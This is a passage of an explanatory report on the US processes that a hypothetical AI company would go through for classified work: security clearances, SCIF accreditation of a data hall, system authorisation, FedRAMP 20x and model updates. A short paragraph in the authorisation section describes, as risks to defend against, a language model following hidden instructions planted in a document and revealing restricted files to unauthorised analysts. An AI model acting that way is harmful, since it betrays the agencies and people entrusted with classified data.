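For Pentagon contractors, a first top secret clearance takes an average of 243 days and a secret one takes 197, according to the latest figures, which DCSA presented in summer 2026. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, published the breakdown.

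| Phase | Top secret (days) | Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation: submitting and checking the application | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

Adjudication takes more than half the time at both levels. A year earlier, in early 2025, contractors' cases spent longer in investigation than in adjudication (ClearanceJobs, 2025). Adjudication is now the bottleneck largely because DCSA cleared so much of the investigation backlog.

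According to the oversight office's slides, 23,800 contractor cases were waiting for investigation and 5,800 for adjudication at the end of September 2025. By 21 February 2026, the investigation queue had shrunk to 13,500, but the adjudication queue had more than doubled to 12,100, so the total fell by only about 4,000 cases.

In March a DCSA official said that a push to close simple cases quickly should improve adjudication times by the following quarter. The summer averages don't show whether the push worked. DCSA adds a case's time to the average when the case closes, so closing old cases raises the average even as it shortens the queue.

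### Why the published times disagree

Published figures for how long a top secret clearance takes range from about two to eight months. The figures below all describe roughly the same period, April to June 2026.

| Days | Whose cases | Share of cases | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 | Pentagon contractors | All | All three |
| 146 (projected) | Everyone | Fastest 90% | All three |
| 97 | Pentagon contractors | All | Investigation only |
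| 82 | Everyone | All | Investigation only |
| 67 | Everyone | Fastest 90% | Investigation only |

Reported clearance times differ most when some count only one phase and others count all three. An official may be right that investigations now take 67 days, but that figure covers only one phase, so Petrie would be wrong to expect her clearance in ten weeks.

Reported averages also depend on whether the slowest tenth of cases is counted. The standard Congress set in 2004 left those cases out, and the government switched to counting every case in 2026. The switch raised the reported average for a top secret-level investigation from 67 days to 82 but did not lengthen any investigation.

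Contractors also wait longer than the government-wide averages suggest. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator, explained on ClearanceJobs that those averages include a very large number of military recruits. He wants DCSA to publish the full distribution of waiting times every month, because applicants can't tell from an average whether most people finish near it or a few very slow cases pull it up.

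The top secret wait for contractors has probably fallen from its peak, though the change of method makes trends hard to read. According to the oversight office's slides, the fastest 90% of contractor cases took 239 and 241 days in the two quarters from October 2024 to March 2025, and 293 days in a later quarter. The latest figure of 243 days includes the slowest cases, so the fastest 90% must have taken less. ClearanceJobs described contractors' times as still rising, but warned against comparing the new figures directly with older ones.

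Even figures for the same quarter can differ. The Performance Accountability Council's progress report for January to March 2026 put top secret-level investigations at 57 days. The council's next report gave 90 days for that quarter, also based on the fastest 90% of cases. The lower figure may cover only the end of the quarter, when DCSA was working fastest, but the later report doesn't explain the change.

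### The audit of the clearance data

GAO's audit shows that some of the older numbers were wrong. ODNI, which oversees clearances across the government, collects statistics every quarter from more than 100 agencies. GAO recalculated the April to June 2024 statistics for seven of them from records of individual cases and compared the results with the figures the agencies had reported.

Of 305 statistics, 118 were inaccurate and 73 were incomplete, a combined 63%. About half of the inaccurate ones were off by 50% or more. The timing figures, which ODNI watches most closely, were the least accurate, with 36 out of 42 off by 1% to 63%.

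The headline failure rate drops to 57% without the National Capital Planning Commission, a small agency that ODNI had only recently identified as having to report. The commission supplied none of its 39 statistics, which make up more than half of the incomplete ones. GAO also did not choose the seven agencies to represent the rest, though they report on over 90% of people with clearances. It could not check whether the case records were correct, so it may have missed errors.

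The most serious fault was in how DCSA calculated average times for the fastest 90% of cases. The agency removed the slowest tenth separately for each phase, when it should have removed the tenth with the longest total times and used the remaining cases for every average. Suppose that, of ten applicants, one has a very slow investigation and another a very slow adjudication. The correct method removes only the applicant with the longer total time, so the other's delay still counts. DCSA's method excluded both delays from the averages for their phases.

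From 2020 to 2024, the error made clearances look faster than they were and affected the figures for 95% of clearances across the government. In one case, ODNI concluded that the Pentagon had met a target for contractors that it had missed. DCSA accepted the finding and said it had corrected the method for data from October 2024 onwards.

GAO also found that ODNI counted from the day an applicant submitted the form, which left out the time spent completing it and correcting any errors. This could be up to 15 days. ODNI planned to include this time in a new measure from fiscal 2026.

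GAO recommended that ODNI check agencies' data systematically and monitor whether agencies follow guidance on data quality. ODNI neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, but said it lacked the staff and systems to audit other agencies. Until someone audits the data, the published times are a rough guide, too unreliable to show small changes from one quarter to the next.

### Continuous vetting

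Until recently, the government reinvestigated cleared people at fixed intervals, typically every five years for top secret. DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check for arrests, debts, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity, among other things. Cleared people must still update their forms every five years.

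When a check turns something up, the system sends an alert. Staff first confirm that it concerns the right person and that it matters. They may then ask for an explanation, order an investigation, or send the case to an adjudicator, who can withdraw the clearance. DCSA can learn of an arrest within days, rather than years as under the old system.

DCSA has enrolled about 984,000 contractor employees and has found it easier to generate alerts than to resolve them. At the committee's latest meeting, contractors complained that there is no deadline for resolving an alert and no published figure for how long it takes. Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that DCSA has since begun gathering more information on how staff handle alerts. The Department of Homeland Security does publish average resolution times for its own workforce, which range from about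 15 to 71 days depending on the part of the department.

If an alert came up about Petrie's taxes, she might go on working in Larkfield's data hall but be unable to move to another classified contract until DCSA had dealt with it. That makes little sense as security, because an alert serious enough to stop her from moving should also keep her out of the hall. Contractors also said that DCSA sometimes contacts the employee first and the company's security officer only later, even though the officer would know how to reach the employee and how urgent the case is.

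Alerts have also added to the investigators' workload. DCSA's inventory of pending investigations, which covers the whole government and not just contractors, fell from 259,000 in September 2024 to 98,000 in January 2026. It then rose to more than 152,000 by the April–June quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). During that quarter, the number of alert cases that needed an investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000, which accounts for about a third of the rise. The rest came from a surge in requests from the armed forces and other agencies.

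The Council had expected the inventory to fall below 100,000 by the end of September. Its main progress report for the same quarter shows 121,000 cases rather than 152,000. The lower count may leave out the alert investigations, which would explain most of the gap, but neither document says so. The inventory is growing by either count, and the Council warns that this could slow investigations again.

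Alerts will increase as DCSA enrolls contractors in an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file. DCSA is starting with contractors who have given prints since May 2018.

### What vetting catches

About 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the appeals office's director. The rate could be this high because nearly all applicants are trustworthy, or because vetting is poor at finding those who aren't.

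Several of the most damaging American spies held clearances while they spied. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, so no investigation at the time of hiring could have found his crime. Ana Montes is a more troubling case, because Cuban intelligence had recruited her before she started at the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. Her vetting missed this, and she spied for 16 years.

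Background investigations depend heavily on the applicant's own account. Ralph Carney's *SSBI Source Yield* (1996), a study for the Pentagon, compared the sources used in top secret investigations and found that applicants themselves were the most productive source of adverse information. Self-reporting works well for debts and past drug use, which most people will admit if they expect investigators to find out anyway, but it works badly for someone whom a foreign service has coached to lie.

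The polygraph is meant to help identify such people, but Ames passed two tests while he was spying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates why screening for spies is so difficult with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence supports. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees also fail. They can reduce that number to about 40 by making the test harder to fail, but then 8 of the spies pass.

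The same arithmetic applies to any check for something very rare, including a background investigation. Officials can't deny clearance to everyone with relatives abroad to stop the few whom a foreign service might pressure, and in AI such a rule would exclude a large part of the workforce.

Defenders of vetting reply that the refusal rate measures the wrong thing. Someone with a secret may never apply, and a company won't nominate an engineer it expects to fail. If an employer withdraws its sponsorship halfway through, the case normally ends without a decision and doesn't count as a refusal. Cleared staff know that officials will keep checking their records, which may deter some from taking a bribe. The former CIA executive adds in the essay that vetting reveals risks that officials would otherwise miss. Even if DCSA clears Petrie, it now knows about her in-laws and can warn her about the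 approaches she should report.

These effects are plausible, and continuous vetting offers some support for the last one, since it regularly produces alerts about matters nobody had reported. But deterrence is very hard to measure, because a spy who never applied leaves no record. Self-selection also keeps out people the government would want. The Council says many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting process. Others may stay away, or avoid treatment, because they wrongly believe they will lose their clearance if they see a therapist. Winkie (2023), in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*, called that belief a "pervasive myth".

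The case for vetting is strongest for ordinary weaknesses that investigators can find, such as heavy debts or a record of mishandling sensitive information, which may mean a person is careless or easier to recruit. It is much weaker for a disciplined spy or an employee who changes sides after years of good work. An engineer who decides to memorise a training method and take it to a rival may leave no trace in the criminal, credit or travel records that DCSA checks. Only colleagues or the company's own monitoring would have much chance of noticing.

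## Accrediting the building

Even after Larkfield has its facility clearance and Joan Petrie has access to SCI, they need a SCIF to work in. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), sets the same physical and technical requirements for every SCIF. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the details, including the spacing of the screws.

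### The steps to accreditation

As with its facility clearance, Larkfield needs a sponsor, but this time it must be a government sponsor that can show the work requires a SCIF. The sponsor also advises on design and construction, according to *An overview of what’s required for the construction* by Adamo Security, a company that builds these rooms. An accrediting official decides whether to accredit the room. For Pentagon contractors, that official works at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which took over the job from the military departments in early 2021, according to MITRE.

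The accrediting official's work starts before construction. Larkfield submits a pre-construction checklist, and the official decides whether to approve the concept. The official and Larkfield's site security manager consider who might attack the site, where it is weak and what it will hold. A TEMPEST specialist studies the drawings to see whether the room needs shielding. Larkfield also keeps a fixed facility checklist, a form that describes the room in detail and, eventually, how it was built.

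The site security manager next writes the construction security plan, which the official must approve before Larkfield awards the building contract. The plan sets out who may enter the site, how guards check them and who may see the drawings. Typical measures include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections.

If the official approves the plan only after building starts, Larkfield has broken the rule. The specification's chapter on construction sets no penalty for this, but Larkfield would have trouble proving that the room is sound, because a late plan can't control who entered the site in the first weeks or what they put inside the walls. The official may accept a departure from the standard only if it is verifiable and gives at least equal protection. Larkfield would probably have to open finished walls for inspection and might have to rebuild them.

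Builders in the United States don't need clearances, but they should be US citizens working for US companies. Permanent residents and some others, such as refugees, may also work on the site if the official makes sure that extra safeguards are in place. According to the National Archives transcript of the March 2026 advisory committee meeting, a contractor representative recalled an official saying a year earlier that the government was considering a citizens-only rule. ODNI's representative did not know what had become of the idea.

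During construction, the site security manager inspects the work and has three business days to report any breach of the plan. When the room is finished, the government inspects it and the official decides whether to accredit it. The official or a deputy then reinspects it periodically.

Ready-made rooms have to go through these steps too. According to the specification, manufacturers who advertise prefabricated or mobile SCIFs as ready for accreditation may be wrong. *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon plans to deploy about 50 mobile SCIFs around the country. An official has to approve each of them.

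### Walls, doors and alarms

A SCIF's perimeter has to be continuous. It includes the walls, floor and ceiling, and every door, window, pipe and duct that passes through them. The walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling, so nobody can climb over them above the ceiling tiles.

The standard wall has three layers of plasterboard around a sound-absorbing filling, with sealant along the top and bottom, to keep people outside from overhearing conversations. The doors must also meet the acoustic standard, unless the company declares that nobody will discuss SCI in the room.

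Openings are the easiest way in, so the rules keep them few and small. A SCIF has one main door. Emergency exits can't be opened from outside and have alarms that work around the clock. Windows must not open, and those within 18 feet of the ground need alarms and protection against a break-in. An air duct opening larger than 96 square inches needs steel bars or a grille to stop a person crawling through, unless it is less than six inches across in one direction. The company must also fit a hatch so inspectors can check the bars.

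While people are working inside, an access control device on the main door admits authorised staff. When the last person leaves, a high-security combination lock and an intrusion alarm protect the room.

How the company stores its material determines how strong the walls must be and how fast guards must respond to an alarm. In closed storage, staff lock everything in approved safes when they leave, while in open storage, material can stay out.

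| Storage | Outer layer of security | Wall | Maximum response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Not required | Standard | 15 minutes |
| Open | Yes | Standard | 15 minutes |
| Open | No | Reinforced with steel mesh or plywood | 5 minutes |

The five-minute limit matches the reinforced wall, which the specification's chapter on overseas SCIFs treats as five minutes of protection against a break-in. Guards who arrive within that time should reach an intruder who is still outside. An outer layer of security gives the guards earlier warning. It can be a guarded military base, a fenced compound with controlled gates, or a building with its own alarms and entry checks. With one of these, the official can accept the standard wall and the longer response time.

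### TEMPEST and the disputed overhaul

Computers, screens and cables give off electromagnetic signals, and an eavesdropper with the right equipment may be able to reconstruct information from them. TEMPEST measures are meant to prevent this. Under the 2021 specification, the company has to shield a SCIF's walls if the TEMPEST specialist calls for it. The specialist does so when the room processes information electronically and its signals would still be too strong at the edge of the area the company can keep under inspection.

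Shielding is usually a layer of foil inside the wall. Metal pipes and cables can carry signals out through the foil, so the specialist may ask for a non-conducting section in the pipe or for grounding.

Contractors expect much tougher shielding rules, but it is unclear how far the change has gone. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) wrote in *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's alert to landlords, that ODNI had already overhauled ICD 705 that year. They said that SCIFs must now have shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors, that many existing ones would need a complete rebuild, and that contractors had four to five years to comply.

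Other evidence suggests that the overhaul was unfinished. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes, contractors were still waiting in March 2026 for a new version of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICS 705-1*, the standard that the technical specification implements. A July 2026 copy of the Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still dates ICD 705 to 2010. The list is weaker evidence than the minutes because it also gives the long-outdated 2012 edition of the technical specification.

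Even so, contractors already face demands for retrofits. At the March meeting their representative, Christopher Stolkey, complained about having to tear out and rebuild walls, and said few companies have spare secure space to use in the meantime. He also said the government's draft tool for assessing TEMPEST risk was heading towards rating everything high risk. He suspected security chiefs with an extra million dollars would spend it first on insider threats, cybersecurity and supply chains.

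He may well be right about an ordinary office, but the argument for shielding is stronger for a hall full of AI chips, because IAPS has doubts about how well the chips resist this kind of spying.

### When the room is an AI data hall

The specification mostly describes rooms where people read, talk and work at desks. An AI data hall can satisfy the same requirements, but several are harder or more expensive to meet there.

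Open storage, which a server hall needs, is manageable in the United States. A large data centre usually stands in a fenced compound with controlled gates, which can count as an outer layer of security. Open storage is much harder abroad. Under the specification, officials should avoid it in countries with a high technical threat. If they use it there, the head of the intelligence agency has to certify that the mission requires it, and cleared Americans should be present around the clock.

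**Power and cooling.** AI servers use far more electricity than office computers, and many need liquid cooling, so thick cables and coolant pipes must pass through the wall. The specification calls for as few of these openings as possible and a single entry point for electricity. Data centre operators generally prefer two separate supply routes, so that one fault doesn't stop the machines. The single entry point is a recommendation, so Larkfield can argue for a second, but each metal pipe or conduit may need its own TEMPEST treatment.

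Shared cooling is also a problem for a company that converts one hall in a commercial data centre. Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building cannot run through the SCIF unless the official approves safeguards, so Larkfield might have to reroute a cooling loop that serves its ordinary customers. It can prepare for chips that need more power, because the rules allow spare conduits through the wall if the builders fill and cap them.

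**Construction crews.** Identity checks and searches are easy for the dozen people who fit out a small office. A large data hall needs many more electricians, pipefitters and other specialists, and Larkfield would have to control the site throughout construction. A citizens-only rule would also shrink the pool of workers. Converting an existing hall would reduce the building work, since the specification accepts brick or concrete walls that are as strong as the standard ones. If Larkfield later expands an operating SCIF, it must put up barriers to keep the builders from reaching or seeing the classified work.

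**Repairs.** Chips, drives and network parts fail regularly in a large cluster, and the person who knows how to fix them may work for the manufacturer. Under the specification's rules for rooms that store the most tightly controlled material inside a SCIF, a visitor without the right access may enter only if staff have put all of that material in containers, out of sight, and a person with full access watches the visitor constantly. A running server can't be put in a container, so Larkfield would have to agree on a substitute with the official, such as shutting down and locking the nearby racks, or use technicians who have the access themselves. If it relies on escorts, it needs one on call for urgent repairs.

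A company can't simply return a failed drive to the manufacturer under warranty if it has held classified data. Companies also lose working drives through spillage, when classified data ends up on equipment not approved for it. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes, the government agency that owns the data decides whether the company may clean the drive or must destroy it. The company needs advance approval for its clean-up method as part of its incident response plan.

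Contractors want to clean solid-state drives and keep using them until they wear out. In March Spinnanger, the Pentagon's representative, said that a senior committee would take up the issue, and asked for specific examples of spillage in data centres. The Energy Department has already finished its procedures for several kinds of contamination. The Pentagon's caution has a technical basis, because a solid-state drive can keep copies of data in areas that ordinary deletion doesn't reach. But an AI cluster may have thousands of drives, so if contaminated drives had to be destroyed, one misplaced file could be very expensive.

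### CoreWeave, Leidos and similar projects

In its July press release on the project with Leidos, CoreWeave (2026) said it plans to provide the chips, networking, storage and software for training and running models. Leidos is to support accreditation, run cyber operations, prepare data, and connect the cloud to the agencies' work. Constantin described clearance rather than chips as the constraint, which would explain why CoreWeave wants a partner with decades of experience in classified work.

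The release announces a partnership but does not describe any part of the classified cloud as operating. It lists features that the companies "envisioned", including training and fine-tuning models on classified systems and tools for intelligence analysts. It gives no site, capacity or opening date and does not name the owner of the accredited data centres. How much computing power the companies install will depend on what the agencies need and what Congress funds.

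A project at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, is further along. In June the agency launched a cloud with Amazon Web Services and authorised it for secret Restricted Data. According to the agency's *NNSA launches Secret/Restricted Data Enterprise Cloud Environment* (2026), it is the first cloud with enterprise-wide authorisation for such data. It will host the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to use AI in science.

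Amazon also offers contractors an alternative to building a classified data hall. It links their existing secure facilities to its own classified cloud, where they can train and run models. The defence company Northrop Grumman is the first to use the service. A contractor still needs an accredited room for its staff, but Amazon is responsible for power, cooling and failed drives.

The Army is bringing private data centres onto its bases. The investment firm Carlyle is to build one at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the operator CyrusOne another at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). Each is likely to cost billions of dollars, and the Army will lease out the land for 50 years. Even on a guarded base, a data hall would need its own accreditation before it could hold SCI.

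### How long accreditation takes

The usual estimate for accrediting a SCIF is 12 to 18 months. Stolkey used it at the March meeting, where he argued that such delays make it hard for contractors to produce more and faster, which the administration wants them to do. The official minutes record the figure as a fact, but in the transcript he said "if it takes 12 to 18 months".

Stolley and colleagues had given the same range five months earlier. They described it as the time for accreditation alone and told landlords to plan for construction as well. Neither they nor Stolkey cited any data or said when the period begins, so the range is best treated as the industry's rule of thumb.

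The contractors MITRE interviewed in 2025 reported that accreditation took anywhere from several months to more than a year. The unpredictability frustrated them as much as the length. One company submitted the same documents that had worked for another site, but its review took three times as long because the regional office wanted different evidence. Another said its accreditation stalled for months without explanation while cleared engineers waited to start.

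Only 43% of the companies that answered MITRE's questionnaire said DIA had applied the requirements similarly in their last few accreditations, and only 40% said the same of later audits. Some companies moved staff to distant SCIFs or rented space temporarily, which cost them money even when DIA eventually approved their own rooms without major changes.

All intelligence agencies must accept a SCIF that one of them has accredited, according to a rule quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010) when ICD 705 came out. Contractors told MITRE that this often fails in practice. Some SCIFs that had operated for years under one military department needed a new review when people from another department joined the work.

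Sharing a SCIF also requires approval, and the wait can lead companies to build rooms they don't need. The four companies that gave MITRE figures for SCIFs waited an average of 10 weeks, but the longest reported wait was 52 weeks. One programme gave up on sharing and built a new server room, with its own ventilation and power, in a building that already had accredited space.

In another case, a customer offered to let a company use its shielded, accredited space, but DCSA refused to allow it, reportedly because of a dispute over who controlled a door. The company had to build a new SCIF in the same building. MITRE heard only the company's account, so DCSA may have had a better reason than the one it gave.

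The Pentagon told MITRE that it has enough SCIFs overall. MITRE did not check this, but pointed out that spare capacity is little use if it is in the wrong place or the people who need it can't get in. The total is especially misleading for AI, because an unused conference room with a secure telephone can't house a cluster of servers.

### Why officials decide case by case

Officials have good reasons to treat similar buildings differently. The specification directs them to assess the threats to each site, including who occupies the neighbouring buildings and whether a hostile country has diplomats nearby. Two identical data halls may need different protection if one stands in a guarded compound and the other shares a wall with an unknown tenant.

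This flexibility also helps contractors. An official can accept a different design if it protects the room equally well, which could include a second power route or an unusual cooling system. A fixed checklist would be more predictable, but a hall that failed one item would have to be rebuilt even if it was secure. Going beyond the standard requires a formal waiver, which gives contractors some protection against an official who asks for thicker walls only out of personal preference.

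Secrecy makes the decisions look more arbitrary than they are. The government classifies its threat ratings and normally classifies any document that links a rating to a SCIF's location, so a company may never learn why its site needs more protection than another. MITRE concluded that design and security could not fully explain the differences in timing, but it relied on contractors, who may not have known about the threats to their sites.

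DCSA, which is responsible for other classified spaces, gives a similar reason for decisions that vary. Its representative, Allyson Renzella, said in March that the agency wants a consistent process but will allow different outcomes where the risks differ.

These arguments justify different requirements for different sites, but not months of silence or long waits because one regional office has too few inspectors. Moving the work back to the military departments would probably not help, because contractors had complained about inconsistent requirements and timelines under them too. MITRE instead recommends lending DIA experienced staff until it clears the backlog, setting deadlines for each stage, and publishing each region's processing times. Those figures would show whether particular regions are slow, and DIA could publish them without revealing the threat to any site.

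## Authorising the computer systems and the models on them

Larkfield's server hall is accredited, but nobody may use the servers for classified work yet. To get them authorised, Larkfield has to take the servers, the cloud software and the language model through the Risk Management Framework, a procedure that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote and federal agencies share. DCSA's NISP Authorization Office runs the procedure for contractors. According to the office's page, *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, DCSA's rules follow NIST's standards.

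### The six steps and the signature

Before the framework's six steps, Larkfield prepares by assigning roles and deciding what counts as part of the system. For example, it could include the software that feeds documents to the model or leave that software to the agency.

1. Categorise the system. Larkfield rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. A leak of top secret files would rate high. If analysts can manage for a day without the model, availability might rate low.
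2. Select the controls. These are safeguards from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and range from login rules to the disposal of old drives. The ratings determine a starting set, which Larkfield adjusts with the government's agreement.
3. Implement them. Engineers configure the system and write a security plan that describes how it meets each control.
4. Assess them. Assessors read the records, interview staff and test the system to find out whether the controls work as the plan describes.
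5. Authorise the system. An official reviews the plan, the assessors' findings and a dated list of the weaknesses that Larkfield still has to fix, and then decides.
6. Monitor it. Larkfield keeps checking the controls and reports changes that could affect security.

The authorising official is always a government official. For most contractor systems the official works at DCSA, but for a system that holds SCI, like Larkfield's, the official works at an intelligence agency. By signing, the official accepts the risk that remains after the controls are in place, including the risk to other agencies and to the country. The official can also attach conditions or refuse to sign. An authorisation typically lasts up to three years.

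With a language model, some of the remaining risk is hard to measure. A document might contain hidden instructions that the model follows, or the model might reveal material from a restricted file to an analyst who has no need-to-know. Larkfield can reduce the second risk with an ordinary access control that lets the model read only the files the person asking may see. But nobody can test every possible prompt, so the official has to accept some uncertainty about how the model will behave.

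Contractors told MITRE that officials interpret the framework in conflicting ways and accept different evidence. DCSA published a new guide to the process in October 2025. It replaced a manual from DSS, as the agency was called until 2019. At the March 2026 advisory committee meeting, contractors asked DCSA's regional offices to treat the new guide as guidance, not another set of requirements. DCSA was still preparing to move contractors to the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue, which came out in 2020.

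### What DCSA's 64 days cover

William Vaughn, deputy head of DCSA's cybersecurity office for contractors, told the March meeting that authorisation took 64 days on average, against a limit of 90. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, DCSA had authorised 548 systems since the fiscal year began in October and extended 119 existing authorisations.

That pace is probably just enough to keep up. If each of the roughly 4,550 active systems needs a new decision every three years, about 1,500 decisions come due each year. DCSA was issuing authorisations and extensions at a combined rate of about 1,440 a year, or about 1,180 without the extensions, though the period included a six-week government shutdown.

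The 64 days cover only DCSA's own assessment and authorisation process. They exclude the months a company spends designing and installing the system and writing the security plan, as well as the earlier decisions on the company, its people and its building.

For some systems, other offices also have to finish before DCSA starts. Vaughn gave two examples: classified infrastructure that several companies share, and expedited connections to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret-level network. In both cases the company must first satisfy the Pentagon's intelligence and security office, its chief information officer, its chief information security officer, its cyber defence command and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs its networks. A small AI company would probably need one or both of these arrangements, because it can't easily build its own classified data hall.

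The average also doesn't show differences between systems. A single workstation in a locked room and a large cluster each count as one authorisation, and DCSA gave no breakdown by type. Larkfield can't use the figure because DCSA won't be authorising its SCI system.

### The ladder for cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) exists so that a cloud provider with 20 federal customers doesn't have to go through 20 assessments from scratch. It reviews a cloud service once, for unclassified use, and agencies can reuse the result when they make their own authorisation decisions.

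The Pentagon adds its own requirements, grouped into Impact Levels. DISA gives a cloud service a provisional authorisation at one of these levels, but the military customer's authorising official must still approve each system that will run on it. The Pentagon has merged Level 1 into Level 2 and Level 3 into Level 4.

| Level | Information | Provider's staff | Location | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
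| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity | Basic background check | United States, its territories or Pentagon premises | Software keeps customers apart; they may include the public |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | US persons with a fuller investigation | As Level 2 | Stronger software barriers between customers |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems | As Level 4 | As Level 2 | Hardware that only federal customers share |
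| 6 | Classified, up to secret | US citizens with a secret clearance | Cleared facilities in the same places | Hardware physically separate from unclassified systems |

The Pentagon has published cloud requirements for data up to secret, but not for Level 7, which, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), covers top secret and other highly sensitive data.

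The largest step is from Level 5 to Level 6. A US company can reach Level 5 with permanent residents on its staff and without a facility clearance. For Level 6 it needs the clearance, staff who are cleared citizens, and separate machines for classified work, which it has to buy or rent even if its existing servers are excellent.

A company can avoid much of this by building on a cloud that is already authorised. It then inherits the provider's controls, such as guards, locks, backup power and much of the network security. If Larkfield rented space in an authorised top secret cloud, its security plan could cite the provider's evidence for those controls and concentrate on the model, the user accounts and the connection to the agency's documents.

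Inheriting security controls works less well when nobody has settled who is responsible for each one. For example, a cloud provider may supply the tools for recording user activity, but the customer has to switch them on and read the records. MITRE found that companies and officials often had different expectations about inherited controls, and that one office might not accept another's evidence. Customers also inherit the provider's weaknesses, so a flaw in a shared cloud can affect every system built on it.

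### FedRAMP's faster route

In late 2024, a final FedRAMP authorisation took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and the programme had authorised just over 350 services in 13 years (FedRAMP, 2025). It then cleared its backlog and finished 144 authorisations in fiscal 2025, according to its own history.

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced 20x, a replacement for its older process, Rev5. Providers describe their security in long documents under Rev5, but under 20x they supply measurements, many of them automated, which FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators. For example, a company might submit a continuous record of how quickly it patches its servers instead of a paragraph about how it patches them.

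FedRAMP has also replaced its low, moderate and high levels with classes. Class B corresponds roughly to low, Class C to moderate and Class D to high. Class A is a new entry level that a company can reach with an existing private security audit. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, FedRAMP (2026) gives the provider 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher.

FedRAMP issued the first full certifications in the second half of 2026. It granted a Class A certification on 25 August, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*, and announced the first full Class C on 2 November, for the AI search company Perplexity. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* counted seven Class A certifications by then and no full ones in Classes B or D. OpenAI's ChatGPT holds an earlier pilot certification in Class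 C, and Google's Gemini for Government holds one in Class B. Nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, are going through the certification process.

It is too early to tell how fast 20x will be for a newcomer. Perplexity had already gone through the pilot, and agencies were using its product before it was fully certified. Class D, the most demanding class, is also the least developed. FedRAMP was still consulting on requirements for a Class D pilot in October, according to its change log.

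FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) states that the new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and that the programme will take no new Rev5 applications after 11 June. Existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028, according to FedRAMP. A company certified under either Rev5 or the new rules still needs the Pentagon's additional review to reach Impact Level 4 or above.

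### When the developer releases a new model

The Risk Management Framework works best for systems that change slowly. The owner reports any change that is likely to have a real effect on security, and the official decides whether the authorisation still holds. AI developers release new models every few months, so an agency could face this decision several times during one three-year authorisation.

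For unclassified cloud services, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) classifies adding a model to an AI service FedRAMP has already approved as an "adaptive" change, as long as it doesn't expose federal data to new services. The provider doesn't need permission beforehand, but must tell its government customers within 10 business days after finishing the change.

The rules are stricter for a new AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, for example if the provider will train on that data or send it to another company. FedRAMP calls this a "transformative" change. The provider must announce its initial plans at least 30 business days ahead and its final plans at least 10 business days ahead, then report again after making the change and after checking the result.

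Before these rules, providers had to give 30 days' notice of every significant change, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. FedRAMP wanted to spare agencies work and give them new capabilities "without undue delay" (FedRAMP, *Delivering Significant Change*, 2026).

FedRAMP's distinction depends mostly on what happens to the data. Replacing a model with one that runs on the same servers and reads the same files will usually count as an adaptive change, even if the new model is much better at hacking or refuses different requests. This is reasonable for a chatbot that can only answer questions, but riskier for an agent that can run code and change files, because the new model's abilities affect how much damage it could do with the same permissions. The provider decides which category a change falls into, but must keep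 records that FedRAMP can inspect.

Requiring approval for every new version would have drawbacks too. Agencies would use older models for longer, and some of those are easier to trick with malicious instructions. Officials would also have to review many updates that make little difference.

FedRAMP's rules don't govern classified systems, where the authorising official decides how much review a new model needs. Notifying the government after changing the model will probably not be enough there. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June 2026, orders national security agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not define a material modification, but replacing the model would almost certainly count as one.

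### New chips and isolated networks

Hardware raises a similar problem. FedRAMP's examples don't include AI chips, but they cover comparable cases. Adding capacity is routine and requires no notice. Replacing a component with a similar one is adaptive if the company has to adjust its security plan. Replacing the software that manages the whole cluster is transformative.

A new generation of AI chips usually needs new drivers and firmware, and often new networking equipment, so installing it would probably be at least an adaptive change. On a classified system, Larkfield would have to update its hardware inventory and security plan, analyse the effect on security and retest the affected controls. If the chips needed more power or cooling, Larkfield would also have to involve the official who accredited the room under ICD 705.

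Getting a model onto a classified network takes several steps because the network has no connection to the internet:

1. The developer calculates a digital fingerprint of the weights file and signs it.
2. Authorised staff scan the file for malicious software on an unclassified machine.
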